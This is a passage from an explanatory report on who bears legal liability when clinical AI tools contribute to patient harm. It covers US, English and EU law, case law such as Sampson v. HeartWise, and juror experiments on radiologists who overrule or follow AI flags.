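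That rule is enough to fill in a table of eight combinations. The AI's advice may be right or wrong for the patient, it may match the standard of care or depart from it, and the clinician may follow or reject it. The table is based on the assumptions that a clinician who rejects standard advice departs from the standard, and that only the wrong choice harms the patient.

| AI's advice | AI is | Clinician | Patient | Clinician's likely liability |
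|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the standard of care | Right | Follows | Unharmed | None, no injury |
| Matches the standard of care | Right | Rejects | Harmed | **Liable** |
| Matches the standard of care | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | None, met the standard |
| Matches the standard of care | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | None, no injury |
| Departs from the standard of care | Right | Follows | Unharmed | None, no injury |
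| Departs from the standard of care | Right | Rejects | Harmed | None, met the standard |
| Departs from the standard of care | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | **Liable** |
| Departs from the standard of care | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | None, no injury |

HealthExec's account of the paper lists the same two risky combinations: rejecting advice that follows established guidelines, and following non-standard advice that turns out badly. In two other rows, the patient is harmed but has no good claim against the clinician.

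In this table, a clinician who provides standard care is never liable, whatever the AI recommends. According to MedTech Dive, Price and colleagues therefore see an incentive for clinicians to use AI only to confirm decisions, even where the software could improve on current practice.

The table simplifies medical practice. Often several treatments are acceptable, and a doctor can then reject standard advice and still meet the standard of care. The table also fits treatment better than diagnosis, because no guideline covers what a particular scan shows. For a head CT, advice "matches the standard" if a competent radiologist reading the same images could have reached the same conclusion.

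The standard of care can also change. Price and colleagues, as HealthExec quotes them, expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they hold physicians liable for rejecting its advice. In the table, doctors who followed wrong, non-standard advice would therefore escape liability before doctors who rejected correct, non-standard advice became liable.

### Working through a wrong warfarin dose

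Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how much liability depends on the details. Medical Protection is the trading name of the Medical Protection Society, a member-owned organisation that helps doctors and dentists with negligence claims.

A 69-year-old woman takes the blood thinner warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. She has recently had a short bout of diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP's practice enters her blood results into an AI dosing system, which recommends an increase in her warfarin. The GP agrees. A week later the woman is in intensive care after surgery for bleeding in the gut. Her INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, is far above the recommended range.

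The GP owed her a duty of care. To decide whether he breached it, experts would want to know her INR before the change, the size of the increase and whether he took account of her illness. Diarrhoea and vomiting can alter the effect of warfarin, so a careful GP might have repeated the blood test first. Medical Protection calls the recommendation unsafe and inappropriate. If the experts agreed, the case would fall under one of the table's two liability rows, in which the AI gives wrong, non-standard advice and the clinician follows it.

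The woman would still have to prove that she would probably not have bled on her old dose. The high INR a week after the increase helps her. But if the illness had already pushed her INR up, the GP could argue that she would have bled anyway.

If the patient's INR had been too low and most GPs would have raised the dose by the same amount, the advice would have matched the standard of care. The GP would probably not be liable, even though the dose harmed her. Her remaining claim would be against the developer.

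Doctors can face a claim for rejecting good AI advice as well as for following bad advice, and Medical Protection argues that this puts them in a difficult position. GPs have a good defence in either case if they did what competent colleagues would have done on the same facts. The harder problem is that they have to judge this during a short appointment, while a court can take days over it. A rejected recommendation that proved correct would also look bad in the record, because it would show that the GP had been offered the right answer.

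### How confirmation moves responsibility to the clinician

If software's output takes effect without a clinician's approval, the developer can hardly blame a clinician for the decision. Once approval is required, the developer can argue that it undertook only to supply information and that its label left the diagnosis to the clinician. It can also argue that the clinician's decision, rather than the software's error, caused the injury. This causation argument is weaker if the developer could foresee that clinicians would follow the output, especially if it designed the screen to encourage them to do so.

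Confirmation also makes the clinician easier to sue. The log shows that she accepted the output, whereas proving why a neural network produced it may require expensive experts and the developer's records. Medical Protection uses the term "liability sink" for a clinician who bears the liability for a product she did not design and may barely understand.

In its second hypothetical case, an AI system highlights nothing on the chest X-ray of a 64-year-old man with a three-month cough. Reassured by this, a consultant radiologist reports no significant abnormality apart from a prominent area that he attributes to the aorta. Six months later, doctors find lung cancer that has spread to the bones, and the man dies within months. A review of the first X-ray finds an abnormality that should have prompted further investigation.

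The AI's failure to flag the X-ray may explain the radiologist's mistake, but it gives him little defence, since his job was to read the X-ray himself. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions often misled experienced radiologists, and he could cite this as evidence that other competent radiologists would have made the same mistake. But an expert witness would struggle to defend relying on the absence of a flag if this went against the instructions on the label.

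The man's family would also have to prove causation. In Medical Protection's example, the claim is that an earlier diagnosis would have allowed chemotherapy "with the potential for clinical response". In an ordinary English claim, the family must show that earlier treatment would probably have made a difference to the harm they are claiming for, so a potential response is not enough.

### What the Alabama Supreme Court decided

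The Alabama judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (SC-2022-0847, 26 May 2023, available on Justia) is considerably narrower than the claim it is sometimes cited to prove, that developers can protect themselves by leaving the final decision to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the software developer in the case escaped liability because its licensing agreement did this.

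Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic, owned by two family doctors, used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, whose employees entered them into software. This rule-based software compared each result with fixed protocols and labelled it "normal" or "abnormal". Nothing in the judgment suggests that it learned from data.

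Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements came back as normal. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the software's summary report. A nurse practitioner then went through it with Sampson and, according to his mother, told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of an arrhythmia caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition. The doctor later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died.

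Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and she appealed. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling that HeartWise was not liable in negligence, but gave several reasons:

- The licence gave HeartWise the tasks of supplying the software, entering the data correctly and returning the report. Under clause 2.4, the clinic retained "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Interpreting scans, diagnosing Sampson and referring him to a specialist were the doctors' responsibility.
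- The widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and she had no evidence of either.
- She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but she had not said so in her complaint, and her experts did not testify to it. Her cardiologist said the programme was unsuitable for a 29-year-old and blamed the clinic for using it.
- Her allegations concerned medical care, which falls under Alabama's medical liability statute, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

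No justice dissented from this part of the decision. The clause mattered because it helped show which tasks HeartWise had taken on. The court did not hold that such a clause excuses a developer's own mistakes. It agreed that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it identified data entry and accurate protocols as HeartWise's responsibilities. A patient with evidence that faulty software had changed an abnormal result to a normal one would have had a much stronger case.

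The court also revived two other parts of the lawsuit. The allegation that HeartWise's advertising was fraudulent could proceed because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on its website when choosing the clinic. Justice Cook dissented on this point, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" on the form that asked how he had heard about the clinic. The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors also went back to the trial court, because the clinic and doctors had never asked for judgment on those claims. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the doctors had been negligent.

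### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

American product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states apply to drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to use and what to tell the patient. The doctrine developed because doctors could weigh a drug's risks for an individual patient far better than the patient could from a printed leaflet.

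The developer of a bleed detector would argue that it warned radiologists about missed bleeds and false flags, so it did not have to warn patients. This defence requires an adequate warning. If the manual omitted a known weakness on scans from older machines, a radiologist's confirmation of the output would not by itself protect the developer. The defence also applies only to claims about warnings, so a patient can generally still argue that the software was badly designed.

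The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a doctor chooses a drug for a patient, while a hospital committee usually chooses the detector, and the radiologist may never have seen its manual. Courts could decide that warning the hospital was enough, or that the developer had to make sure the information reached the radiologist. With an autonomous system such as LumineticsCore, no clinician reviews the individual result, so there is less reason to treat a clinician as the intermediary.

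Advertising may also weaken the defence. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court declined to apply the doctrine in the usual way to a manufacturer that had advertised its contraceptive directly to patients. HeartWise's website raised a similar concern under fraud law, because a company that tells patients its product finds hidden disease cannot easily claim to communicate only with doctors.

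Claims against American developers face two further obstacles. Courts disagree on whether software is a "product". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court also held that federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Court had allowed such claims more readily in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) for devices cleared through comparison with an existing product, the route Annalise took. A developer that submits to the stricter review may therefore get more protection from lawsuits.

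### Hospitals and indemnity clauses

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, including their negligent use of AI. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a bleed detector without checking whether it works on its own scanners, failing to train staff or ignoring reports of missed bleeds. Phillips (2026) argues in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that doctors may reasonably say they can't assess every tool, but that someone in procurement surely must. This division of work is sensible because a radiologist sees one case at a time, while the hospital can compare thousands.

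In England, an NHS trust also has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains responsible for proper care even if it delegates part of the work. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. It can try to recover the money from the developer afterwards, under their contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one liable party claim a share from another.

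The contract between the hospital and the developer often matters more than the Act. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay £2 million after software misses a bleed. If the developer has promised to cover losses from software defects, the hospital can recover the money. If the contract caps that promise at a year's fees of £80,000, the hospital may have to bear most of the loss. A hospital can also promise to cover any claim against the developer that arises from clinical use, and could then have to pay for an error that a court blamed on the developer.

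The patient is not a party to indemnity agreements between the developer and the hospital, so they don't normally reduce her claim. They determine who ultimately pays, though a promise from an insolvent developer is worth little. A developer might agree to cover software errors only if a clinician reviewed each output as the manual required. A hospital whose radiologists confirmed outputs without reviewing them could then lose its protection, and the audit log could be used as evidence against it.

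### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it much easier for an injured person to claim against the developer. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it imposes liability without fault, so they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. It expressly treats software, including standalone AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Importers and certain other companies in the supply chain can also be liable, including those that substantially modify a product.

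A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed wouldn't prove a defect, because a detector with a published sensitivity of 87% can be expected to miss about one bleed in eight. A patient would have a better argument if the software performed far worse than advertised, or if an update made it miss bleeds it would previously have found. The Directive covers defects that arise after sale through updates or continued learning while the product remains under the manufacturer's control.

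Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product. A developer could argue that its software was safe because the label required a radiologist to read every scan. The patient could respond that automation bias is well known, so the developer should have expected radiologists to rely on the software too much. Courts have yet to settle how much weight to give the label.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

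A patient rarely has the developer's test results. Under the Directive, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. In the head CT case, she might obtain validation results for small bleeds, complaints from other hospitals and the reasons for choosing the threshold. The developer can also ask for relevant evidence from her.

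The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a medical device, an interface that made wrong outputs very hard to override might count as such a breach. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

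If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or causal link, even after disclosure, the court must presume that defect or link once the patient shows it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules help the patient most when evidence about the model is incomplete, and much less when the records show that the design was careful and the clinician ignored a clear warning.

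#### When a clinician was careless too

Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. If defective software missed a bleed and a radiologist then carelessly signed "no haemorrhage", the patient could still recover her full loss from the manufacturer, which could seek a share from the hospital under national law. The radiologist's signature would therefore matter less than in American or English negligence claims. The defect must still have contributed to the injury, however, and the manufacturer could deny that it did if the radiologist would have missed the bleed even without the software.

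The company cannot use a contract to reduce this liability towards the injured person. Medical Protection says this prevents manufacturers from using contracts with hospitals or clinicians to dilute their responsibility. But the rule protects the injured person's claim, so it would probably not stop a hospital from agreeing to reimburse the manufacturer for compensation paid to the patient.

#### The date and national laws

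Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive (Arnold & Porter, *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*). The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A detector that a hospital installed in 2024 stays under the 1985 rules, at least until someone substantially modifies it, and lawyers will probably disagree about which software updates count as substantial modifications.

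A directive works mainly through national legislation, so patients' rights depend on whether their country has transposed it. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't sue a private company under the Directive itself, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Two patients injured by the same software in neighbouring countries could therefore have different rights in early 2027.

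### The software gap in England and Wales

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault, but it was written for physical goods. It probably covers AI built into a scanner, but probably not software that a hospital downloads or uses through the internet. Clyde & Co similarly suggest that radiology equipment containing AI may be a product, while a chatbot may not be. A patient injured by software outside the Act would have to prove that the developer was negligent. This distinction makes little sense for patients, because an algorithm can miss a bleed whether it is built into a scanner or supplied separately.

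The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group of legal experts, published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it to cover harm that nobody intended. It is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but judges and lawyers may find it persuasive while there are few decided cases.

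The Taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with most AI harm. AI has no legal personality, so a patient cannot sue the software. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a professional can be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to check its outputs effectively. Clyde & Co add that a clinician who doesn't understand a tool well enough will struggle to show that she used it with reasonable care.

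A clinician can also be negligent for not using AI. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours. But under *Bolam* the radiologist has a defence if a responsible body of radiologists would also work without it, as long as their reasons withstand logical analysis. That defence will get harder to maintain as more departments adopt the software and publish good results.

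The Taskforce says courts could apply an existing rule on causation called material contribution to damage. Under this rule, a patient whose injury had several combined causes can sometimes succeed by showing that the negligence contributed more than trivially. She may still struggle if her complaint is that a doctor failed to use AI, because she has to show what the software would probably have found. A hospital that keeps the software version and settings can run the scan through it again, but a chatbot's answer may depend on the doctor's exact question and change from one attempt to the next.

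The statement leaves a gap when a clinician reasonably relies on wrong output. Clyde & Co expect the clinician to argue that she was not negligent. If she succeeds, the patient must claim against the developer or supplier. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). The maker of a dedicated bleed detector would find it harder to argue that a missed bleed was unforeseeable, but the patient would still have to prove that the maker was careless if the software is not legally a product.

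#### Proposals for reform

Medical Protection wants Parliament to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, and warns that doctors could otherwise be held wholly liable for following bad AI advice. It has an interest in this change, since moving claims to developers would reduce the cost of protecting its members. Doctors' personal exposure is also smaller than the warning may suggest, because the state generally covers claims arising from NHS hospital work and, in England, from NHS general practice. There is still a case for reform, because a patient harmed by faulty software can be left with no practical remedy if the doctor was not at fault.

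In its *Product liability* consultation, open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, the Law Commission provisionally proposes that software and AI should count as products however companies deliver them. It also proposes letting courts presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate, so the present law will probably continue to apply to patients in England and Wales for some time.

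Medical Protection expects the new EU Directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 under the post-Brexit arrangements, even without implementing legislation from Westminster. A patient in Belfast could then have a no-fault claim that is unavailable to a patient in Liverpool. However, it is uncertain how courts would apply the Directive without such legislation.

### What American doctors want

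The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI in an issue brief reported in late October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the brief's central argument as being that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

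Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state legislation. The legislation would protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

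The AMA has a good argument about information that physicians can't check. Its example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor who sees only the recommendation may have no way of noticing the problem. Holding her liable would do little to prevent the error, whereas the developer could make the software display the data it used.

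The phrase "as intended" would cause problems, however. If a radiologist ignores the label and approves a flag without looking at the scan, she has not used the product as intended, and the protection would presumably not apply. The court would then have to decide how carefully she reviewed the scan, much as it already does in a negligence case. A developer could also narrow the protection by listing more checks on the label than anyone could perform in a normal shift.

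Shielding physicians from liability could also leave patients worse off unless they had a workable claim against someone else. The AMA wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers and vendors, and possibly on health systems that require their products. But a patient who lost her malpractice claim might recover nothing if she then had to prove a design defect in software that a court didn't regard as a product. Compulsory insurance would help her only after she had established that the company was liable.

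Bettelheim also reports hospitals' and device makers' positions on related questions, though not as direct replies to the AMA. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. That fits the AMA's wish to hold developers responsible, but is harder to reconcile with its demand that hospitals answer for products they require doctors to use. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring burdens unrelated to a product's risk. Neither position settles who should compensate a patient when a doctor confirms an output she had no practical way to check.

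## How fear of liability changes what clinicians, hospitals and developers do

Because few real malpractice cases have involved AI, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. There is much less evidence on whether fear of a lawsuit changes what clinicians do.

### A missed bleed, with and without a flag

The psychologist Michael Bernstein of Brown University led an experiment with 1,334 US adults, published in NEJM AI in 2025. Participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was then sued by the patient or the patient's family. The five versions of each case differed in whether the radiologist used AI, what the AI found and whether participants learned its error rate. Everyone answered one yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist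 liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

| AI's result (error rate not given) | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Overruling a correct AI flag raised the share of people who sided against her by 13 to 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI also missed the finding, the share did not differ significantly from the one without AI, so agreeing with the software gave her little protection. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing an abnormality the AI correctly found could be worse for radiologists than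 missing it with no AI.

Jurors who react this way aren't necessarily unreasonable, since a flag is a warning and a radiologist who ignores one has more to explain. But the strength of the warning depends on how often the flags are false, which these participants did not know.

### When jurors learn the error rate

Another group learned that the AI had a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning half of its flags were wrong. In the brain bleed case, this cut the share siding with the plaintiff from 72.9% to 48.8%. Participants were then no more likely to side against a radiologist who overruled a correct flag than against one who had used no AI.

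Bernstein's team also tested the effect of telling participants that the AI had a false omission rate of 1%, in the version where the AI missed the finding too. The share of participants who sided against the radiologist fell from 50.0% to 34.0% for the bleed and from 63.5% to 56.4% for the cancer. With about 130 people in each group, the drop for the cancer could easily be due to chance.

The two error rates seem to help the radiologist for opposite reasons. If half the AI's flags are false, ignoring one looks sensible. If the AI is almost always right when it finds nothing, a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

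The researchers chose rates that favoured the defence, and other rates might hurt it. In the RAPID ICH study, 79% of flags at a Danish hospital were false, and a radiologist there could cite that figure, which would help her even more than 50%. The manufacturer could respond with its figure of 100% specificity for the newer version, which implies no false flags. Lawyers would then argue about which version, patients and type of bleed the rate should cover. A radiologist whose hospital had never measured its own rate would have to rely on one from elsewhere.

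An average error rate can also mislead a jury. Software whose flags are wrong half the time may still be right about nearly every large bleed, because calcifications and other small bright spots cause many of the false flags. A juror who applied the 50% figure to a large bleed would be too lenient toward a clinician who dismissed the flag.

### Two readings of the same scan

The team's second experiment appeared in Nature Health in 2026. Its 282 participants judged the case of a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with a possible stroke. Doctors had to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage.

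About half the participants read that the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The rest read that the radiologist interpreted it first without AI and then again with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. These counts give a difference of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

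AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading figure is close to the figure for radiologists who used no AI. It also reports that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

The experiment can't show which part of the procedure persuaded people, because the radiologist in the second version both looked twice and formed a judgment before seeing the flag. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the flag visible both times, would have separated the two effects. If a second look is enough, a hospital could limit the extra work by asking radiologists to reopen only the scans on which they disagree with the AI, about a quarter of the total on the Danish figures. If the judgment has to come first, radiologists would have to assess every scan before seeing the flag.

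The hypothetical patient suffered the same injury whether or not the radiologist did a second reading, so jurors were rewarding the procedure itself. That incentive is useful if reading first helps radiologists catch errors, but wasteful if it only produces a better record for court.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had US adults read in March 2020 about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, so a higher score means less blame.

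In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

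| Dose given and AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
| Standard, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

*The article prints 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.

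In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.2 points whichever dose the physician gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.7. Price and colleagues concluded in their legal analysis that a physician who provides standard care is safe from liability whatever the AI recommends. But these participants rated a physician who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice slightly below one who gave five times that dose with the AI's support.

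By 2023, the AI's agreement added only 0.4 points to US participants' ratings, and the standard dose added 0.3. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a replication. The overall pattern supports that, but the effect of the AI's advice had shrunk by about two-thirds. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the later survey also worded the question differently, which may explain part of the change.

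The German physicians were more lenient than either public, but they still rated a physician who rejected standard advice significantly below one who accepted it. The analysis included only 248 of them, all from four academic hospitals, and they may have less experience of court work than the experts German judges appoint.

Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. If she is confident that the AI's standard advice would injure her patient, following it for legal protection would be a poor choice, because preventing the injury usually prevents a lawsuit too.

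### What a written case leaves out

A vignette takes a few minutes to read, whereas a real jury may hear days of evidence from competing experts, look at the scan and then deliberate. Expert testimony that most radiologists would have missed this bleed could matter more than the AI's flag. Even with the short text, 693 of the 2,060 people who finished the 2020 study failed the comprehension checks, although including them did not change the results.

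The percentages measure individual support for the plaintiff, not how often patients would win. If twelve people drawn at random voted independently before deliberating, a majority would favour the plaintiff about 39% of the time with individual support at 50.0%, and about 92% of the time with support at 72.9%. Group voting could therefore increase the effect of a flag, while expert evidence and discussion could reduce it.

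The cases also stated as fact much of what a patient normally has to prove, including that the bleed was there and that missing it caused the damage. In England, a judge would decide such a claim without a jury.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that most radiology malpractice lawsuits never go to trial. Tobia and colleagues reply that the likely verdict still affects settlements. A plaintiff's lawyer who expects a jury to hold it against a radiologist that they overruled an AI flag will demand more money, and the hospital's insurer may pay it. Nobody has yet shown this with actual settlements involving AI. The experiments are better evidence that overruling a correct AI increases blame than of how much money that blame would cost a radiologist.

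### Following every flag

Radiologists had reasons to worry about missed findings before AI arrived. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. In that analysis, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 in the most recent period. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, over 52% of respondents to a survey of breast imagers named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

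The same review reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A radiologist who wanted to avoid a recorded disagreement with the AI could report a bleed whenever the software flagged one. At a false discovery rate of 50%, half of flagged patients have no bleed. Some of these patients would stay in hospital for observation or stop taking blood thinners they need. A patient with a stroke could miss thrombolysis.

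She would more likely hedge by writing "small haemorrhage cannot be excluded" and recommending another scan. This would be defensive medicine, care that a doctor provides mainly to reduce her legal risk. At the Danish hospital, repeating the scan for each of the 203 false flags would increase head CTs by 24%.

Following a false flag also carries legal risk, since a patient who went without treatment because of it could sue. Bernstein's participants judged only missed findings, so the experiments don't show whether jurors would forgive a radiologist who relied on an AI flag and reported a bleed that wasn't there. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports the research team's warning of biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". The team based this prediction about radiologists on an experiment with members of the public.

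In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32.3%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI bleed detector they used at work. Twenty (30.8%) said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Yet only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, which suggests that radiologists can feel legally vulnerable and still overrule the software. The survey did not examine whether fear of liability had led anyone to change a report.

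A few comments say the AI's result sometimes arrived late, even after the radiologist had signed the report. Following every flag can't solve this problem. One radiologist wrote that a late result "could potentially 'frame' me". The file would then contain a result that disagreed with her report and that she never had a chance to consider, and a jury might not notice that it arrived after she signed.

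*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in the NHS, found that British radiologists became less worried as they used it. Before the software was introduced, liability was their main ethical and legal concern, and some were at first wary of disagreeing with it. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could also see the patient's history and earlier images. State cover for NHS claims may have made them more willing to override it, although the evaluation did not test that.

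The best evidence of actual behaviour comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, who observed that the share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year. Fear of liability is one more possible explanation for this fall. To isolate its effect, researchers could compare hospitals that keep the AI's findings in the permanent record with similar hospitals that delete them, and check whether radiologists accept more false flags where the findings are kept.

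### Avoiding the software

The experiments support working without AI less than they might seem to. A radiologist working alone can't overrule a flag she never sees, but she can still be sued over the bleeds she misses. Suppose she misses 10, each leads to a lawsuit, and the vote shares equal her chance of losing. At 56.3%, she would lose 5.6 of the 10 on average.

If she has software that flags eight of those bleeds and she dismisses every flag, she loses 6.8 cases on average, which is worse than without the software. But if two of the flags lead her to find the bleed, only eight lawsuits remain and she loses 5.4 on average. In this example, avoiding the software makes legal sense only if its flags almost never change her mind.

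Many radiologists want to stop using their AI software, but mostly for reasons other than liability. In the teleradiology survey, only 29.2% recommended continued use. Among the written comments, 22 complained about false alarms or low specificity and five raised legal concerns. Someone who asks the hospital to "remove AI completely" may be frustrated by false alarms from calcifications.

### Approving without looking

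Fear of liability gives clinicians a weaker reason to approve outputs unread. In the vignettes, the radiologist had at least interpreted the scan. Jurors would presumably be much harsher if a log showed that she had never opened the images. Approving without looking makes legal sense only to a clinician who expects nobody to check. Lack of time seems a more likely reason for unread approvals.

In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, an interview study, one physician predicted relying on AI without checking it: "I simply wouldn't check it anymore because I would just blindly rely on it." Other physicians in the study worried that pressure to be productive would encourage such blind trust. Another said that an assistant and a senior physician already both review the findings as a safeguard.

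*Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a physician who assumed that AI-written notes of consultations were accurate even when the conversation was in a language the physician didn't speak. The physician could read and sign such a note but couldn't check it against what the patient had said. The evaluation doesn't link this to liability. If anything, more fear of liability might have led the physician to ask an interpreter.

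### What hospitals could take on

In 2025, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two colleagues argued in a JAMA Health Forum Viewpoint that hospitals leave too much to individual doctors, expecting them to use AI to reduce errors while making them responsible for deciding each time whether to trust it. Myers called this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Rx*, 2025). The Viewpoint also cites research in which people consistently considered the physician more liable than the health care organisation, the AI vendor or the regulator.

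The article predicts that this could increase burnout and errors. It suggests that hospitals give doctors checklists for evaluating AI outputs, track patients' outcomes to learn when the software does well or badly, share the results, and let doctors practise on simulated patients.

Tracking outcomes looks like the most useful of these proposals, because it would give doctors the error rates they need and give radiologists the kind of figure that reduced blame in Bernstein's first experiment. But the same figures could show that a hospital kept using software it knew performed poorly, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to collect them. Checklists carry a similar risk, since an item a doctor skipped on a busy night becomes evidence against her.

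Tacconelli and colleagues expect liability to affect doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' risk management. This seems plausible, because most doctors have to follow their employer's rules and few keep up with experiments on juries. For example, an insurer could ask a hospital to have radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's. Hospitals often buy the software to save reading time, so the hospital would have to weigh that saving against the legal protection.

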